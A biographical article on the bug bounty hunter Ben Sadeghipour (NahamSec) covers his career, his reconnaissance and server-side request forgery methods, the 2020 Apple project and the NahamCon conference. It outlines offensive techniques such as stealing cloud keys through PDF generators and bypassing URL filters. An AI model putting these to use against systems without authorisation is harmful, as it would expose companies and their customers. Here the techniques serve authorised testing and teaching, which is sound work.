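# Ben Sadeghipour (NahamSec): bug bounty hunter, teacher and conference organiser

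## How Sadeghipour became a bug bounty hunter

Ben Sadeghipour, who works online under the name NahamSec, finds security flaws in companies' websites for rewards and teaches others to do the same. He is chief executive and co-founder of HackingHub, a company that trains hackers, and his YouTube channel has more than 188,000 subscribers, according to *Ben Sadeghipour (NahamSec)*, his author page at the security company Snyk. He also organises NahamCon, a free online hacking conference. His rewards had passed a million dollars by February 2025, according to *NahamSec* (2025), an interview on the Phillip Wylie Show podcast.

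Sadeghipour started bug bounty hunting in about 2013 or 2014, when only a handful of companies paid strangers to find security flaws. He was a college student who had hacked as a child but had given it up because he saw no way to make a living from it.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws while following stated rules, usually published on a public web page. In Teleport's *Hacker-Powered Security*, a 2021 podcast episode, Sadeghipour described that page as an agreement between the company and the hackers. Hackers who follow it may attack the company's systems and collect a reward if they succeed. He said most companies will not pursue a hacker who accidentally breaks the rules, but they may refuse to pay.

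The central rule is the scope, the list of systems that a programme allows hackers to test. It normally includes the company's main application, where customers keep their data, but not systems that another firm operates, such as a help desk that runs on Zendesk's software. A large company with a new programme may open only a few systems at first. Some companies also limit how many requests a hacker may send per second, or ask hackers to put their username in each request. Sadeghipour had never found a programme that let him trick employees or customers into giving up their passwords (phishing), because companies want hackers to attack only the product.

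A hacker who finds a flaw writes a report that explains what an attacker could do with the flaw and includes a working demonstration. Sadeghipour tells beginners to ask "So what?" of everything they find. If a flaw lets an outsider switch off someone's notifications, the victim misses a few messages, and the reward is small. If it lets the outsider run commands on a server that holds customer data, the company pays its top rate. The same flaw is worth much less on a marketing site that has no connection to the customer systems.

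The company then checks that the flaw is real, a step known as triage, and rates how serious it is. HackerOne uses a standard method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which Sadeghipour called "a blessing and a curse". He likes it because it gives hackers grounds to argue for a higher rating, and so for more money. The company often pays before it fixes the flaw. After the fix, it asks the hacker to test again. He said he hopes companies fix dangerous flaws quickly, but as a hacker he cares more about whether he is paid in three days or three months.

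Many companies hand part of this work to a bug bounty platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for others and handles the reports. Sadeghipour, who worked for HackerOne at the time, advised companies to begin with a private programme, open only to a few invited hackers, because a public launch can bring in thousands of reports overnight. He had built a programme this way at a media company he did not name. It started with ten hackers testing one system, and within about a year 100 to 200 hackers could test almost everything the company owned. He had seen new programmes offer rewards from $100 up to a maximum of $3,000 or $10,000, and he warned that the best hackers would ignore a $1,000 maximum while other companies paid $15,000 or $20,000.

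A vulnerability disclosure programme works in much the same way but pays no money. It is a channel for reporting flaws to an organisation that permits the testing, and the hacker gets recognition at most. Sadeghipour gives the example of a customer who changes a digit in the web address of an invoice and sees a stranger's name and address. Without such a channel, that customer has to search LinkedIn for someone at the company who might listen.

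In GOTO's *Expert Talk*, an interview at a software conference in Copenhagen in 2022, Sadeghipour raised the complaint that these unpaid programmes ask skilled people to work for free. He answered that their purpose is to open communication with companies that are not yet ready to pay. He also recommends them to beginners, because the top hackers go after the money and a novice has a poor chance of finding anything on a paid programme. Early on, he himself tested Yahoo for money and other organisations only for points.

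### From a locked computer to Yahoo

Sadeghipour's interest in hacking came from wanting to play video games on someone else's computer, which the owner kept locked. He recounted in Delinea's podcast *Hacking It Live with NahamSec*, recorded in late 2022, that he first got in by trying one password after another. When the owner switched to a hardware lock, Sadeghipour read the manual to find the default password. He did not know that any of this counted as hacking.

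At 11 or 12 he found online chat rooms where people discussed breaking into email accounts and using Sub7, a program for secretly controlling someone else's Windows computer. He also read hacker forums such as SecurityFocus and Milw0rm, though he wrote in Hadrian's *Building a Hacker Community* (2022) that he only began contributing in his late teens. Later he ran web servers, and after intruders broke into them he set out to learn how to fix the security holes. He found that he enjoyed knowing about the holes more than fixing them, but he stopped because at 16 he could not imagine anyone hiring him for it. In college he divided his attention between computer science and digital marketing, and helped friends start restaurants and other small businesses.

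A suggestion to search the web for "bug bounty" brought him back. He has given two accounts of who made it. In SecurityTrails' 2021 interview *Being Okay With Not Being Okay*, he said it was a recruiter. Sadeghipour had gone to a campus event about US federal government jobs to see how hiring in cybersecurity worked, though he didn't expect to get a job there. He told one of the recruiters that he wanted to work in the field but didn't think he had what it took. The recruiter told him to go home and look up bug bounties.

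In both 2022 interviews, Sadeghipour said he learned about bug bounties from a friend, whom he told Delinea he knew through school. The friend said he should make money from hacking. When Sadeghipour objected that this was illegal, the friend told him to look up the term.

The two stories are hard to merge because he holds back out of self-doubt with the recruiter but out of fear of the law with the friend. Both conversations may have taken place, and he may tell whichever one comes to mind. The friend appears in more interviews, but those two date from the same year, so the repetition adds little. The recruiter story has more detail about the setting. There is no evidence beyond his own recollection to settle the question, and the next step is the same in both stories.

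Sadeghipour told SecurityTrails that Google, Facebook and Yahoo were almost the only companies offering money for flaws at the time. He picked Yahoo. He had used Yahoo Messenger a lot as a child and felt sure he could find something wrong with the company's services. He recalled that Yahoo was just emerging from criticism for rewarding researchers with T-shirts and gift cards worth about $12. He wanted some practical experience and a line on his résumé to show he could learn on his own.

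His first few reports to Yahoo earned him $250. After a while he was finding flaws regularly, and he then reported three cases of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a website's database through an ordinary input such as a search box. Yahoo paid $3,000 for each. He had never had $9,000 in his bank account except when a tuition payment was due. He spent much of it on a car and decided to give bug bounties a few years of his life. He has since been careful not to present this as typical. In the same interview he said it was a misconception that bounties are a quick way to get rich, and that the work takes countless hours of practice and study.

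### Learning from other people's reports

Beginners could practise on deliberately vulnerable software such as Damn Vulnerable Web App, but hardly anyone explained how they had found a flaw in a real company's website. Sadeghipour thought this was because hackers who explained their methods were training others to compete with them for money.

Sadeghipour read practically every report he could find on Hacktivity, HackerOne's public feed, where a report can appear once the company and the hacker are done with it. The company decides whether to publish it. By his account, Shopify published everything, while other companies published nothing. A published report shows a beginner a flaw that a real company accepted as valid, which a practice exercise cannot do. He also read a few books, including *The Web Application Hacker's Handbook*, and spent most of his remaining time hacking.

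He had no certificates, and still had none in 2022. He could write simple scripts but did not consider himself a programmer. He advises beginners to learn the basics of how websites work before trying to break them, but he told Delinea that he skipped that step himself and spent enormous amounts of time looking up each thing he didn't understand. He also told Delinea that he would have no career without the write-ups other hackers had posted, and that this was why he published his own.

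Sadeghipour did all of this in time meant for his degree. He describes a loose agreement with most of his professors that he would show up for quizzes and exams and they would let him get by however he liked. He learned the material from YouTube in the week before midterms and finals. When he went to class, he sometimes ran scans against Yahoo on his laptop. The university put him on probation and told him to improve or leave.

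By then he was also an intern at HackerOne, which wanted him full time, so he could have dropped out. He chose to finish, taking 16 or 17 units a semester in his last year. Stackforce's *Ben Sadeghipour*, a profile on a site that aggregates career data, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from California State University, Sacramento. His SecurityTrails interviewer said that Sadeghipour had paid his way through his senior year with bounties alone.

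### When he started

His accounts also differ on the date and on which flaw came first. In the SecurityTrails interview, he said he had started eight years earlier, which would be about 2013, with Yahoo. In the Teleport episode, he placed his first find in late 2014 or 2015, on a private programme run through a platform. That flaw was a "self-XSS", which lets users inject code into a web page only against themselves, so an attacker gains almost nothing. The company paid him anyway, because nobody had yet settled what deserved a reward. He later thought he probably should not have been paid. In this version, his "real first bounty" came from Yahoo and changed his direction.

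Two speaker biographies, NorthSec's *Ben Sadeghipour (NahamSec)* and YOW!'s *Ben Sadeghipour*, say that his career as a bounty hunter "took off" in 2014, so he may have started more slowly before then. They share the same wording and so count as one source. Hadrian's article, written after August 2022, says he has more than eight years in the industry, which fits a start in 2013 or the first part of 2014, but not 2015.

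Only the Teleport date conflicts with a first report in 2013 or early 2014 and steadier success during 2014. He gave that date with some hesitation, remarking that it had been a very long time. The order of the two finds is harder to settle. He may not count a payment that he felt he had not earned.

### Jobs since 2016

Sadeghipour was a loud critic of HackerOne before he worked there. After a blunt meeting at its office, he apologised to Jobert Abma, one of the founders, and asked for a job fixing the things he had criticised. He told SecurityTrails that his internship began in 2016 and that he had been at the company ever since. An undated interview page at HackerOne lists his title as Hacker Operations Lead, and Hadrian's article lists his last post there as Head of Hacker Education.

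He next worked for Hadrian, which sells software that maps what an organisation has online and looks for ways to break in. He was still a vice president there when he spoke in Copenhagen in 2022. He was in his first week of working for himself when he appeared on the Delinea podcast, with a NahamCon event coming up on 17 December, so he must have left Hadrian shortly before that date. In January 2024, Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *Episode 53* (2024) described him as a full-time bug hunter and content creator. Stackforce dates HackingHub to the same month. He referred to HackingHub as his own company on the Phillip Wylie Show in February 2025.

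The months of his job changes come from Stackforce and are consistent with the years he and his employers have given. Stackforce is the only source for two earlier jobs. The first is a year as an application security engineer at Bugcrowd from September 2014, which, if correct, is another reason to doubt that he found his first flaw as late as 2015. The second is a similar job at the streaming company Hulu from March 2016 to January 2017. Hulu could be the unnamed media company where he built a bounty programme, although the dates overlap with his HackerOne internship.

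It is less clear when he lived on bounties alone. He told Delinea that he spent the couple of years after college hunting bugs, but Stackforce lists him as a HackerOne employee from January 2017, so he probably did much of that hunting while earning a salary.

| Period | Work | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to March 2022 | HackerOne: intern, finally Head of Hacker Education | Starting year from his own account in SecurityTrails; final month from Stackforce |
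| April to December 2022 | Hadrian: vice president for research and community | Role and year from Hadrian; months from Stackforce |
| From late 2022 | Independent: content, teaching and bounties | His own account in Delinea |
| From January 2024 | HackingHub: co-founder and chief executive | Role from Snyk; month from Stackforce |

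## How he finds vulnerabilities, and what his rankings show

During most of these jobs, Sadeghipour hunted bounties in his own time, mainly in web applications. He starts with reconnaissance, or recon, mapping an organisation's websites, servers and other online systems before testing them. He told Delinea that recon and bounty hunting go together because every system he finds is another one he can attack. He also sees little need to trick employees or sneak into an office, because a flaw in a public web server can give him access to the same internal network, and he can look for it from home.

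### Mapping a company

Sadeghipour prefers companies that put everything they own in scope. He told Teleport that he starts with the whole organisation and works inwards. He lists the businesses it has bought, its domain names and subdomains, and the blocks of internet addresses registered to it.

Such a list often includes systems the company has lost track of. A developer may put a test site online and leave the company the next day without telling anyone about the site. A company may shut down a server but forget to delete the web address that pointed to it. Or it may block outsiders from reaching an internal site by name but leave it open to anyone who types its IP address. When companies ask Sadeghipour how he found a system, he wonders whether they knew they had it.

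He then picks out the most interesting systems. His favourites are the tools developers use to store, build and release code, such as GitLab and Jenkins. They are usually well hidden, but a hacker who gets into one may find source code and passwords, or be able to run commands. On some companies' GitLab servers, he could read the logs of past builds without an account, and some logs contained access tokens, which work like passwords. At Snapchat he got into a Jenkins server. It belonged to a development environment with nothing very sensitive in it, but it let him run a command on the company's network. He said he used to hunt for the money and now mostly wants to see what a company looks like from the inside.

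### Testing by hand

The attacks he describes often start with something an ordinary user can do. In one case, a company's internal application offered visitors only a login form and a password reset. Sadeghipour guessed URLs until he found a registration page, and signed up. His account could read data but not change it. He used it to collect the other users' email addresses, then tried a few very common passwords on each. This got him into several accounts, some with far more access than his own.

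He also looks for insecure direct object references, the flaw in his invoice example, where a site returns a record without checking who requested it. This can happen on sites that number their users in sequence. The browser sends a user's number to the site's API, the interface programs use to exchange data with it, and a user who changes the number can get someone else's record. Sadeghipour told GOTO that seeing another person's basic profile is not always a flaw, but seeing their address or purchases is. He also finds the problem in modern applications, especially those that serve many organisations, because developers assume that users in one organisation cannot reach another's data.

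Developers also assume that nobody will find a feature if no button leads to it. Sadeghipour can often find it in the JavaScript that the site sends to every visitor's browser. He also tries to work out what a developer had in mind. If a site accepts image uploads, for example, he asks what the developer thought to block and what that leaves open.

In Snyk's *7 tips to become a successful bug bounty hunter* (2024), he advised readers to find a niche. His was insecure direct object references, server-side request forgery and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. He mostly avoided applications built with Microsoft's .NET software. He had also recently begun to test desktop and mobile applications.

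### What he automates

Sadeghipour automates the tedious parts of recon, such as listing subdomains. He told Delinea that he writes a script for any task he runs more than three to five times a day. He once wrote what he called "absolute garbage" versions of common recon tools so that he would understand how such tools work before relying on them.

He exploits flaws by hand unless they are already publicly known. He said he spends hours on dead ends, although people imagine that a top hacker types in a company's web address and waits for a program to break in. He gave the example of an API that returned no data for about an hour, until he accidentally deleted the slash at the end of the address and it returned a list of all the users.

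He conceded that a script could probably have found this. A program could have tried every address with and without the slash in seconds, so the story shows his patience more than any advantage in working by hand. He also said he simply enjoys working manually.

The case for manual work is stronger while someone is still learning. The notes to his Phillip Wylie Show interview advise hunters to automate only after mastering manual exploitation, and to use AI tools to support those skills rather than replace them. A hunter who has never exploited a flaw by hand will struggle to judge whether a tool's result is real.

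### When he stops

A hacker has to show that a flaw is serious without doing the damage. Sadeghipour told GOTO that he would prove he could copy a database without copying it. To show that he can read customer records, he would look up only three or four. If he has to ask himself whether to go further, he stops.

He admitted that this can be hard. Inside the network of a large US retailer, he could open almost anything without a password and was tempted to see how much more damage was possible. He sometimes asks a company for permission to continue, but the retailer refused because its security staff were already unhappy about what he had done.

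His story about the common passwords does not fit the rule well, because he tested passwords on every email address he could see, well over three or four users. This probably happened in about 2019, judging by the passwords he tried, and he stated the rule in 2022, so he may have become more careful. The company may also have allowed the testing, since he had seen some programmes pay for attacks on passwords.

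### Server-side request forgery

Sadeghipour has done much of his research on server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests, often to internal systems the outsider cannot reach directly. He and Cody Brocious, then HackerOne's head of hacker education, spoke about it at the hacker conference DEF CON on 11 August 2019. In *Owning The Cloud Through Server-Side Request Forgery* (Brocious and Sadeghipour, 2019), they traced the problem to user input that applications fail to clean.

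Programs that turn web content into PDF files are a common source of SSRF, and Sadeghipour spent a year researching them. Suppose a site lets customers download invoices. The server puts the customer's name and order into a web page, opens the page in a browser running on the server, and saves the result as a PDF. If a customer enters code instead of a name and the site doesn't remove it, the browser treats the code as part of the page. The code can make the browser load a second page and show it inside the invoice. Because the browser runs on the company's server, the second page can be an internal one that the customer couldn't open directly. The customer can then read that page in the downloaded invoice.

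This is especially dangerous on rented cloud servers. A server at Amazon Web Services (AWS) can look up information about itself at an internal address, and that information may include the keys it uses to reach other services. An outsider who gets the server to fetch the keys can use them too, with whatever permissions the company gave the server. Sadeghipour said that companies often forget to restrict these permissions, so one hacked application gives him access to everything.

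He told Teleport about such a case at the ride-hailing company Lyft. He and others found a previously unknown flaw in a PDF generator that Lyft had got from another firm. Apparently in the same case, he could obtain the keys to an AWS server that he believed produced invoices for Lyft's business customers. Lyft fixed the problem quickly, paid for the report and helped get the other firm to fix its product.

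The DEF CON speakers said they had earned $50,000 in three months from SSRF bugs at large transport, hospitality and social media companies. In their summary, they did not name the companies or say how much each of them earned. Sadeghipour has since named Lyft, Snapchat and Verizon Media as companies where he found SSRF, but did not say which of those finds contributed to the $50,000.

He gave a longer version of the talk at the Texas Cyber Summit that October. *Owning the Cloud through SSRF* (Sadeghipour, 2019) also covered known flaws in Jenkins and in Jira, a program for tracking work, as well as DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes where a web address leads after the server has checked that it is safe.

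To prevent SSRF, Sadeghipour advises companies to handle user input properly instead of deleting whatever matches a list of suspicious patterns, because hackers keep finding ways around such filters. He also wants companies to limit the damage when an application fails. For example, an application that needs only a database and two other services should not be able to contact anything else on the network. He says internal sites need passwords too. He has often found them without any, because the company assumed that only employees on its private network could reach them.

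### The Apple project

Sadeghipour's recon and his interest in SSRF both proved useful in 2020, when he and four other hackers looked for flaws in Apple's systems from 6 July to 6 October. *We Hacked Apple for 3 Months* (Curry, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2020) describes the project. Sam Curry had read about a researcher who received $100,000 for a flaw in Apple's sign-in system. Curry had thought that Apple paid only for flaws in its physical products, but he learned from the programme's page that Apple also promised rewards for flaws in other systems if they seriously affected users. He invited Brett Buerhaus, Sadeghipour, Samuel Erb and Tanner Barnes to join him, and they all agreed without knowing whether Apple would pay.

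Curry credits the recon to Sadeghipour and Barnes, whom he calls the experts in it. They scanned Apple's systems and collected the results in a dashboard, with a screenshot of each site and the technical details of its response. Apple owns a block of nearly 17 million internet addresses. The team counted 25,000 web servers in it, 10,000 of them under apple.com, and another 7,000 domains.

The scans quickly found 22 servers with a publicly known flaw in Cisco's remote-access software. The map also helped the team find other flaws later. In one case, an error message on an Apple events site exposed login details for an internal administration system that the team could not reach. Their recon data included a public server with a similar name, which accepted the login details, and from there the team found a way to run commands.

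In another case, a list of commands from the recon helped the team break into software for managing Apple's warehouses. Clicking "reset password" briefly logged a visitor in as a user with almost no permissions, but that user could still get access to the API. The API offered nearly 5,000 operations, one of which created new employee accounts. Curry spent almost six hours working out how to write a request the API would accept. About two hours later, the team had an administrator account.

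Two of the team's finds closely resemble the examples in the DEF CON talk. Apple had a tool that made advertising banners for books by opening a web page on its own server and taking a screenshot of it. The team registered a book with code in its title, and the tool returned a banner that displayed AWS keys. Buerhaus had written about the same technique in 2017. The team did not expect the keys to give it much further access, because its recon had shown that Apple kept most of its interesting systems on its own network instead of AWS.

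SSRF on Apple's own network was harder to exploit. The team found nearly a dozen ways to make Apple's servers send requests, but they did not let it read the replies. Near the end of the project, it found one that did, in the iCloud feature that opens email attachments in Apple's word processor. The feature was supposed to check that it fetched files only from a single Apple site, but the team wrote an address that passed the check and led somewhere else. Sadeghipour warns against filters because of this kind of failure. The team showed that it could reach a store of Apple's source code, and reported the flaw without opening any of the code.

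The team reported 55 flaws to Apple, which usually fixed them within one or two working days. The hackers themselves rated 11 of the flaws critical, 29 high, 13 medium and 2 low.

By 8 October 2020 Apple had made 32 payments totalling $288,500, or about $9,000 each, and Curry expected more to follow. The report gives no breakdown of how the five divided the money. Each of them had worked for a few hundred hours. At 300 hours each, the payments by that date came to about $190 an hour. The report attributes most of the flaws to the team, so readers can't tell how many Sadeghipour found himself.

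### Leaderboards

A leaderboard is a platform's public ranking of hackers by the points their reports earn. HackerOne calls its points reputation, and every hacker starts with 100. According to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*, a hacker gains 7 points when a company resolves a report and loses 10 when it closes one as spam. A bounty can add as many as 50 points, depending on its relative size. A resolved report that earns all 50 therefore brings 57 points, one more than eight resolved reports without bounties.

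HackerOne also uses the points to make hackers with a high reputation eligible for invitations to private programmes, and to limit how many reports a hacker can submit when their reputation falls. But a rank on one platform leaves out much of a hacker's work. Apple takes reports directly, for example, so the 2020 project would not have improved Sadeghipour's rank on HackerOne.

Sadeghipour told GOTO that he had been very competitive early on and was always in the top 10. He seems to have meant on both HackerOne and Bugcrowd, but the transcript reads "hired by crowd", which is probably a mishearing of "Bugcrowd" and not evidence that the company employed him.

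A 2023 speaker biography on the conference-scheduling site Pretalx gives his most recent numbered rankings, 25th on HackerOne and 95th on Bugcrowd. The training company SANS has the same text, undated, on its website. He may have dropped out of the top 10 because he stopped competing or because more hackers had joined, but the ranks alone don't show which. The BSides Nashville conference, where he was a keynote speaker in May 2026, called him "top-ranked" but gave no position.

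By 2022 he thought a high rank "doesn't mean anything" beyond the competition itself, though he said it gives a hacker bragging rights, credibility and more opportunities. The 2023 biography uses his ranks this way, listing them in its second sentence, before any of the companies he has hacked. In June 2025 an AI system from XBOW took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard after submitting more than 1,000 flaws in a few months, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*.

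### How many flaws he has found

Sadeghipour's biographies also say how many flaws he has helped to find. Most of the figures come from conference pages, including BSidesSF's *Hackers Don't Care About Scope* (2023). The 2021 figure comes from the Teleport podcast host's introduction.

| Date | Claimed total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Over 500 | Brocious and Sadeghipour |
| October 2019 | Over 600 | Sadeghipour |
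| 2021 | Over 685 | Teleport |
| 2023 | Over 1,000 | BSidesSF; Pretalx |
| 2024 | "Thousands" | YOW! |
| May 2026 | Over 1,000 | BSides Nashville |

Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so these figures are probably his own, and none is a count published by a platform. Most of the biographies say he "helped" find the flaws, which would include team efforts such as the Apple project.

The August 2019 biography gives him a more junior job title than the October one, so he may have written it much earlier and taken more than two months to find the additional 100 flaws. "Thousands" is harder to accept. It literally means at least 2,000, so he would have had to find about as many flaws in a year or so as in the previous decade. Snyk also uses "thousands" on his author page, but the 2026 biography returns to "over 1,000", which is the safer figure.

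## Building a hacker community at HackerOne and NahamCon

HackerOne invited Sadeghipour to the meeting that led to his job there. He gave his hosts "a ton of feedback", decided only after he got home that he had been too harsh, and apologised to Abma. When he told SecurityTrails this story, he did not list his complaints or say which of them HackerOne later fixed.

### His posts at HackerOne

Sadeghipour joined HackerOne as an intern in 2016. By 2017 he was a technical account manager, the title he used on a panel at Cloudflare's summit that year. Technical account managers usually help customers use a product, which at HackerOne means helping them run a bug bounty programme. HackerOne introduced him as Hacker Operations Lead in an undated interview, probably from the next couple of years.

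By 2021 he was Head of Hacker Education, according to SecurityTrails and the RSA Conference. He probably took over the role from Cody Brocious, who still held it when the two men spoke at DEF CON in August 2019. He may have done so soon afterwards, because a biography in Infosecurity Magazine gives him the new title and credits him with finding "over 600" flaws, the total he was using in October 2019.

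Sadeghipour appeared on the Cloudflare panel with Katie Moussouris, who had advised the Pentagon on its bug bounty and founded the consultancy Luta Security. Moussouris said her company stops organisations from opening a bounty too early. Some had never received a report of a flaw when they came to her. If a bounty turns up mostly easy flaws, she said, an intern could have found them. Sadeghipour, whose employer sold bounty programmes, also conceded that they were not the only solution. A bounty might reveal a default password that nobody had changed for years, but he wanted companies to change their default settings and update their software routinely.

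When the moderator asked why he had got into hacking, he put curiosity first, the chance to make a difference second and money third. He later told Teleport that he used to hunt for the money, so the job he was representing in 2017 may have influenced the order he gave.

Sadeghipour told SecurityTrails that working for a platform had not changed his outlook much, except that he now appreciated how many people spend "countless hours" making the programmes work. That is a small change for someone who had arrived with so many complaints, and he still worked for HackerOne when he described it. But his advice to companies the same year, to begin with a few invited hackers, shows that he had learned to consider the work of running a programme.

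### Hacker101 and h@cktivitycon

His education role at HackerOne included work on Hacker101, the company's free training programme, which Sadeghipour said he wished had existed when he was a beginner. He also thought hacker education could offer more than puzzles and videos of slides. He spent much of his time finding ways for hackers to earn money besides bounties and jobs. For example, they could get paid to make lessons or run workshops for Hacker101, which gave experienced hackers a reason to share their methods.

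HackerOne held its conference, h@cktivitycon, online on 31 July and 1 August 2020, after the pandemic forced the company to cancel an event in Las Vegas. According to Eugenio's *Recap of h@cktivitycon 2020*, 12,000 people registered and 20 speakers gave talks. Viewers watched on the live-streaming site Twitch and chatted on Hacker101's Discord server. They could also have their résumés reviewed in a "Career Corner" or practise hacking internet-connected devices with the group IoT Village.

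Alongside the talks, HackerOne ran a 48-hour capture the flag (CTF) contest, in which players solve purpose-built security puzzles. It had more than 95 levels, and over 10,000 people played. The top three teams won more than $5,000 between them.

Eugenio does not mention Sadeghipour. According to a later biography on SC World, Sadeghipour helped organise h@cktivitycon and the Red Team Village, a section of DEF CON for people who simulate attacks on organisations. It is unclear how much he contributed to either event.

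### From a charity event to NahamCon

Sadeghipour had already put on two online conferences of his own before h@cktivitycon. The first, VirSecCon (Virtual Security Conference), raised money for the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society in 2020. Class Central's *VirSecCon 2020*, a list of the recordings, begins with an opening ceremony by Sadeghipour and Heath Adams, who teaches hacking online as The Cyber Mentor. Fredrik Alexandersson, a Swedish hacker and video maker known as STÖK, gave the first talk.

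Sadeghipour told Delinea that about 3,000 people watched and that the event raised $55,000, all of which went to the charity. A year earlier, he had told SecurityTrails that it raised "over $50,000". Adams alone had raised more than $10,000. Google, Amazon and other companies sponsored the event, but Sadeghipour did not say how much of the money came from them.

His accounts of the planning are harder to reconcile. In 2021 he said his original goal had been to hack and donate his bounties, because the pandemic had left many people unable to give as much as they had hoped. In 2022 he said that he, Adams, STÖK and the security researcher John Hammond had planned an online conference without knowing that a pandemic was coming. Its date happened to fall in the first week, when everybody was stuck at home.

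Both versions could be true if the group had chosen the format and date before the pandemic made the fundraising more urgent. But he gave the 2021 version closer to the event, and in that version the pandemic was part of the reason for holding it. After retelling, the later version may make the timing sound luckier than it was.

After VirSecCon he missed going to conferences, which lockdowns had stopped, so he decided to organise another. He and his team could not think of a name they liked, and he settled on NahamCon. He felt strange about using his own name, but other online personalities had done so. InfoconDB's *NahamCon 2020* dates the first edition to 13 and 14 June 2020, about seven weeks before h@cktivitycon. In late 2022 he said it was NahamCon's fourth year, although it was the third. He may have been counting events instead of years.

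### What he kept and what he left out

Sadeghipour had spoken at and attended many security conferences, and he designed NahamCon based on what he liked and disliked about them. He found most of them too broad. A single programme might cover attacking companies, defending them and monitoring their networks, while he wanted to learn how to break into websites. He assumed others did too, so he focused NahamCon on offensive web security.

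Anyone can watch for free, without following or subscribing to his channel. Sponsors cover the costs, and he told Delinea that he gives much of what they provide back to the audience as prize money and vouchers for training courses and books. HackerOne was a sponsor in 2021, while he worked there.

NahamCon has no hall of sales booths. Sadeghipour said he had nothing against them, but that hackers would rather learn from a talk than speak to sales staff. Sponsors and partners instead reach hackers by putting on parts of the programme. In 2021 the training company INE and its eLearnSecurity brand supported a Career Corner, and Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice, contributed to the "villages", side rooms with their own talks and workshops. YesWeHack (2024), a bug bounty platform that sponsored the 2024 edition, used its announcement to promote a workshop on getting past web application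 firewalls.

He also recruited Hammond to build the CTF, and said that one year's prizes came to $5,000. Some of the puzzles are meant to attract people. *Technical Support*, a player's notes on the December 2022 contest, describes one that Hammond wrote to send players to the conference's Discord server, where the answer was in the description of the help channel. Just Hacking Training's *CTF* (2025), which offers an archive of the 2025 contest, lists several "crazy easy" puzzles and a very hard one by Hammond.

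Sadeghipour told SecurityTrails that NahamCon sets aside tracks and panels for mental health and works with professionals to find approaches that suit how security people live and work. He thinks people in security attach a stigma to seeking help, and that conferences should discuss mental health more often.

### Speakers by invitation

Unlike most security conferences, NahamCon has no open call for papers. Sadeghipour follows the research hackers publish during the year and invites the people whose work he likes. Before the December 2022 edition, he replied publicly to two people in Europe who had just posted their findings on Twitter, and both agreed to speak.

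Inviting speakers whose work Sadeghipour has already read suits a conference with a narrow subject. He knows that the work is relevant and that the speaker can explain it, and he can add a finding that is only a few weeks old. Speakers don't have to write a proposal that a committee may reject, and an invitation can reach a capable hacker who would never have thought of applying.

It also means that speakers have to get his attention. He may never notice a newcomer with good research but few followers, and he can't find work that hasn't been published. HackerOne took the other approach for its own conference in October 2020. Its *Security@ 2020 Call for Speakers is Open* (2020) invited proposals from people with lessons about working with hackers or an unusual security career to describe, so even a beginner could apply.

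The known line-ups suggest that familiar people do well under Sadeghipour's system. STÖK spoke at VirSecCon and has hosted NahamCon at least twice. Justin Gardner, a bug bounty hunter who spoke at h@cktivitycon, co-hosted NahamCon in 2024 and later returned to speak. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two people and hosts need experience anyway. A count of first-time speakers would be better evidence, but neither Sadeghipour nor NahamCon appears to have published one.

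Inviting speakers is probably the right choice for the focused programme Sadeghipour wanted. But free entry and easy puzzles help newcomers only as attendees, and giving a talk would do more for their careers. He could keep most of the focus by inviting the main speakers and opening a few short slots to applicants.

### When Discord filled up

Sadeghipour underestimated how many people would come in 2021. He had put that year's villages on Discord, and during the conference his moderators told him that the server was full and some people could not get in. He told SecurityTrails that "we figured it out", without explaining how. He called the moment his favourite of the event because it showed him how big the conference had become.

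The size of his wider community is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine put it at "hundreds of active hackers", the RSA Conference at more than 1,000, and SecurityTrails at more than 30,000 on Discord. The last two both say he had found over 700 flaws, so they probably date from around the same time, and active membership is unlikely to have grown thirtyfold between them. The 30,000 more plausibly includes everyone who had joined the server, most of whom may seldom have posted.

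Sadeghipour told Delinea that he never planned to build a community. As a new bounty hunter he wanted to belong to something, so he joined Twitter and published his findings. He answered "who cares?" when other hackers asked why he was creating competition for himself.

### Later editions

In December 2022 NahamCon added a European edition and moved to two events a year. By then Sadeghipour had stopped hosting. He said he wanted the conference, which bears his name, to be less about him, and that he would concentrate on organising it and bringing people together. He has not hosted any later edition whose hosts are known, although in 2024 the conference still streamed on his YouTube channel.

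| Edition | Dates | Hosts | Teams in the CTF | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not known | STÖK and Jason Haddix | Not known | Delinea |
| Europe 2022 | 17 December | Farah Hawa | Not known | Delinea |
| 2023 | Not known | Not known | 2,519 | SneakBytes |
| 2024 | 23–25 May | John Hammond, Joel Margolis and Justin Gardner | Not known | YesWeHack |
| 2025 | 23–25 May (CTF) | Not known | 2,946 | *NahamCon CTF 2025 Writeup* |
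| Winter Edition, apparently 2025 | 17–18 December | STÖK | Not known | NahamCon |

The team counts come from players who reported their own rankings, in SneakBytes' *NahamCon CTF 2023 Writeups* (2023) and *NahamCon CTF 2025 Writeup*. By these counts, the number of teams grew about 17% in two years. The counts are a poor guide to how many people watched the talks, since many viewers never enter the contest and many players may skip the talks. The only audience figure Sadeghipour gives in these interviews is the 3,000 for VirSecCon.

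NahamCon's 2024 edition ran its CTF over three days, with workshops on the second day and talks on the third. The *Winter Edition* lasted two days, with workshops on the first, talks on the second and a 36-hour CTF from HackingHub throughout.

At least four of the seven talks on NahamCon's programme were about AI. Gardner opened the day by asking whether hackers who work by hand should now start using AI, a question that applies directly to how Sadeghipour works. Another speaker covered using language models to search for flaws on a larger scale. A third talk introduced the techniques and vocabulary for hacking AI applications, and a fourth described lessons from a month of exploiting AI agents that write code or operate a computer. The remaining talks included one on Microsoft's systems and one on web applications built with its ASP technology.

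BSides Nashville still introduced Sadeghipour as NahamCon's organiser in May 2026, but that does not establish that he held an edition that year.

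## Teaching through live streams, videos and courses

Sadeghipour had just left Hadrian to make videos and teach full time when NahamCon held its first European edition in December 2022. According to Stackforce, he started as a content creator in January 2018, when he worked for HackerOne. He told Delinea that he got into it right before the pandemic, which gave him more free time and a large audience looking for something to watch. He may have posted only occasionally during the first two years.

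### Hacking in front of an audience

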